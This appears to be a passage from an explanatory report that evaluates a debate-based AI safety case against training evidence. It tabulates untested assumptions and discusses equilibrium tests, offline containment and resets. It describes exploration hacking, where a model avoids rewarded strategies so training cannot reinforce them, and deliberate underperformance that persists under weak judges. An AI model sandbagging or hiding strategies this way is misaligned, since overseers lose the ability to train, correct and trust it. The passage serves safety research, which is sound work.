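1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by using any other strategy.
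2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps this fraction small.
4. The setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

These claims depend on several assumptions, and the experiments have tested only some of them.

| What the safety case needs | Evidence from training |
|---|---|
| The debaters approach an equilibrium | Partly tested in mathematics |
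| They don't avoid strategies that would earn more reward | Early tests, but no guarantee |
| Winning debates leads to few mistakes | Partly tested in mathematics |
| Obfuscated arguments don't pay | Not tested |
| Enough useful questions have stable arguments | Not tested |
| Human judgements are good enough | Not tested with people judging during training |
| Further training keeps mistakes rare during use | Not tested |
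| Mistakes have limited consequences | Not tested |

The best evidence about whether training reached an equilibrium comes from matches that Kenton and colleagues arranged between versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different stages of training. At first, later versions did better against earlier opponents. After about 40% of training, neither player improved steadily, and there was no clear sign that they were cycling through strategies. These results would be expected if the players were near an equilibrium, but also if both were stuck. Bob's difficulty in persuading the judge makes it plausible that they were stuck.

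A model might also get stuck on purpose through exploration hacking, where it avoids trying a strategy that would earn more reward so that training can't reinforce that strategy. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding Alice fixed while training Bob further. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. Kenton and colleagues tried a milder test by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. She soon learned to ignore the instruction, and under the standard judge her accuracy reached about the same peak as before. But Brown, Kirch and colleagues found in 2026 that with weaker judges and longer debates, training can take longer to remove deliberate underperformance.

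The second claim is difficult to assess from accuracy alone. After debate training, Alice still got about a quarter of the problems wrong at her best, but a model trained on correct answers got about as many wrong. Most of her mistakes may therefore reflect limited ability. Buhl and colleagues need to know how often a capable system would give a wrong answer because it is rewarded for doing so, and mathematics problems with short solutions give it few opportunities to hide a wrong answer. They also assume a protocol that prevents obfuscated arguments. In their sketch, the system returns no answer when an argument isn't stable.

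For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues multiply the most damage a single decision could do by the number of decisions before the next round of training. If a bad decision costs at most $1,000 and developers retrain the system after every 200 decisions, the damage before a correction is at most $200,000. Buhl and colleagues would limit the damage further by running the research agent in an offline data centre and resetting it regularly. A wrong answer to a competition mathematics problem does no damage, but a false result about whether the next model is safe could still do far more than any single decision in this example.
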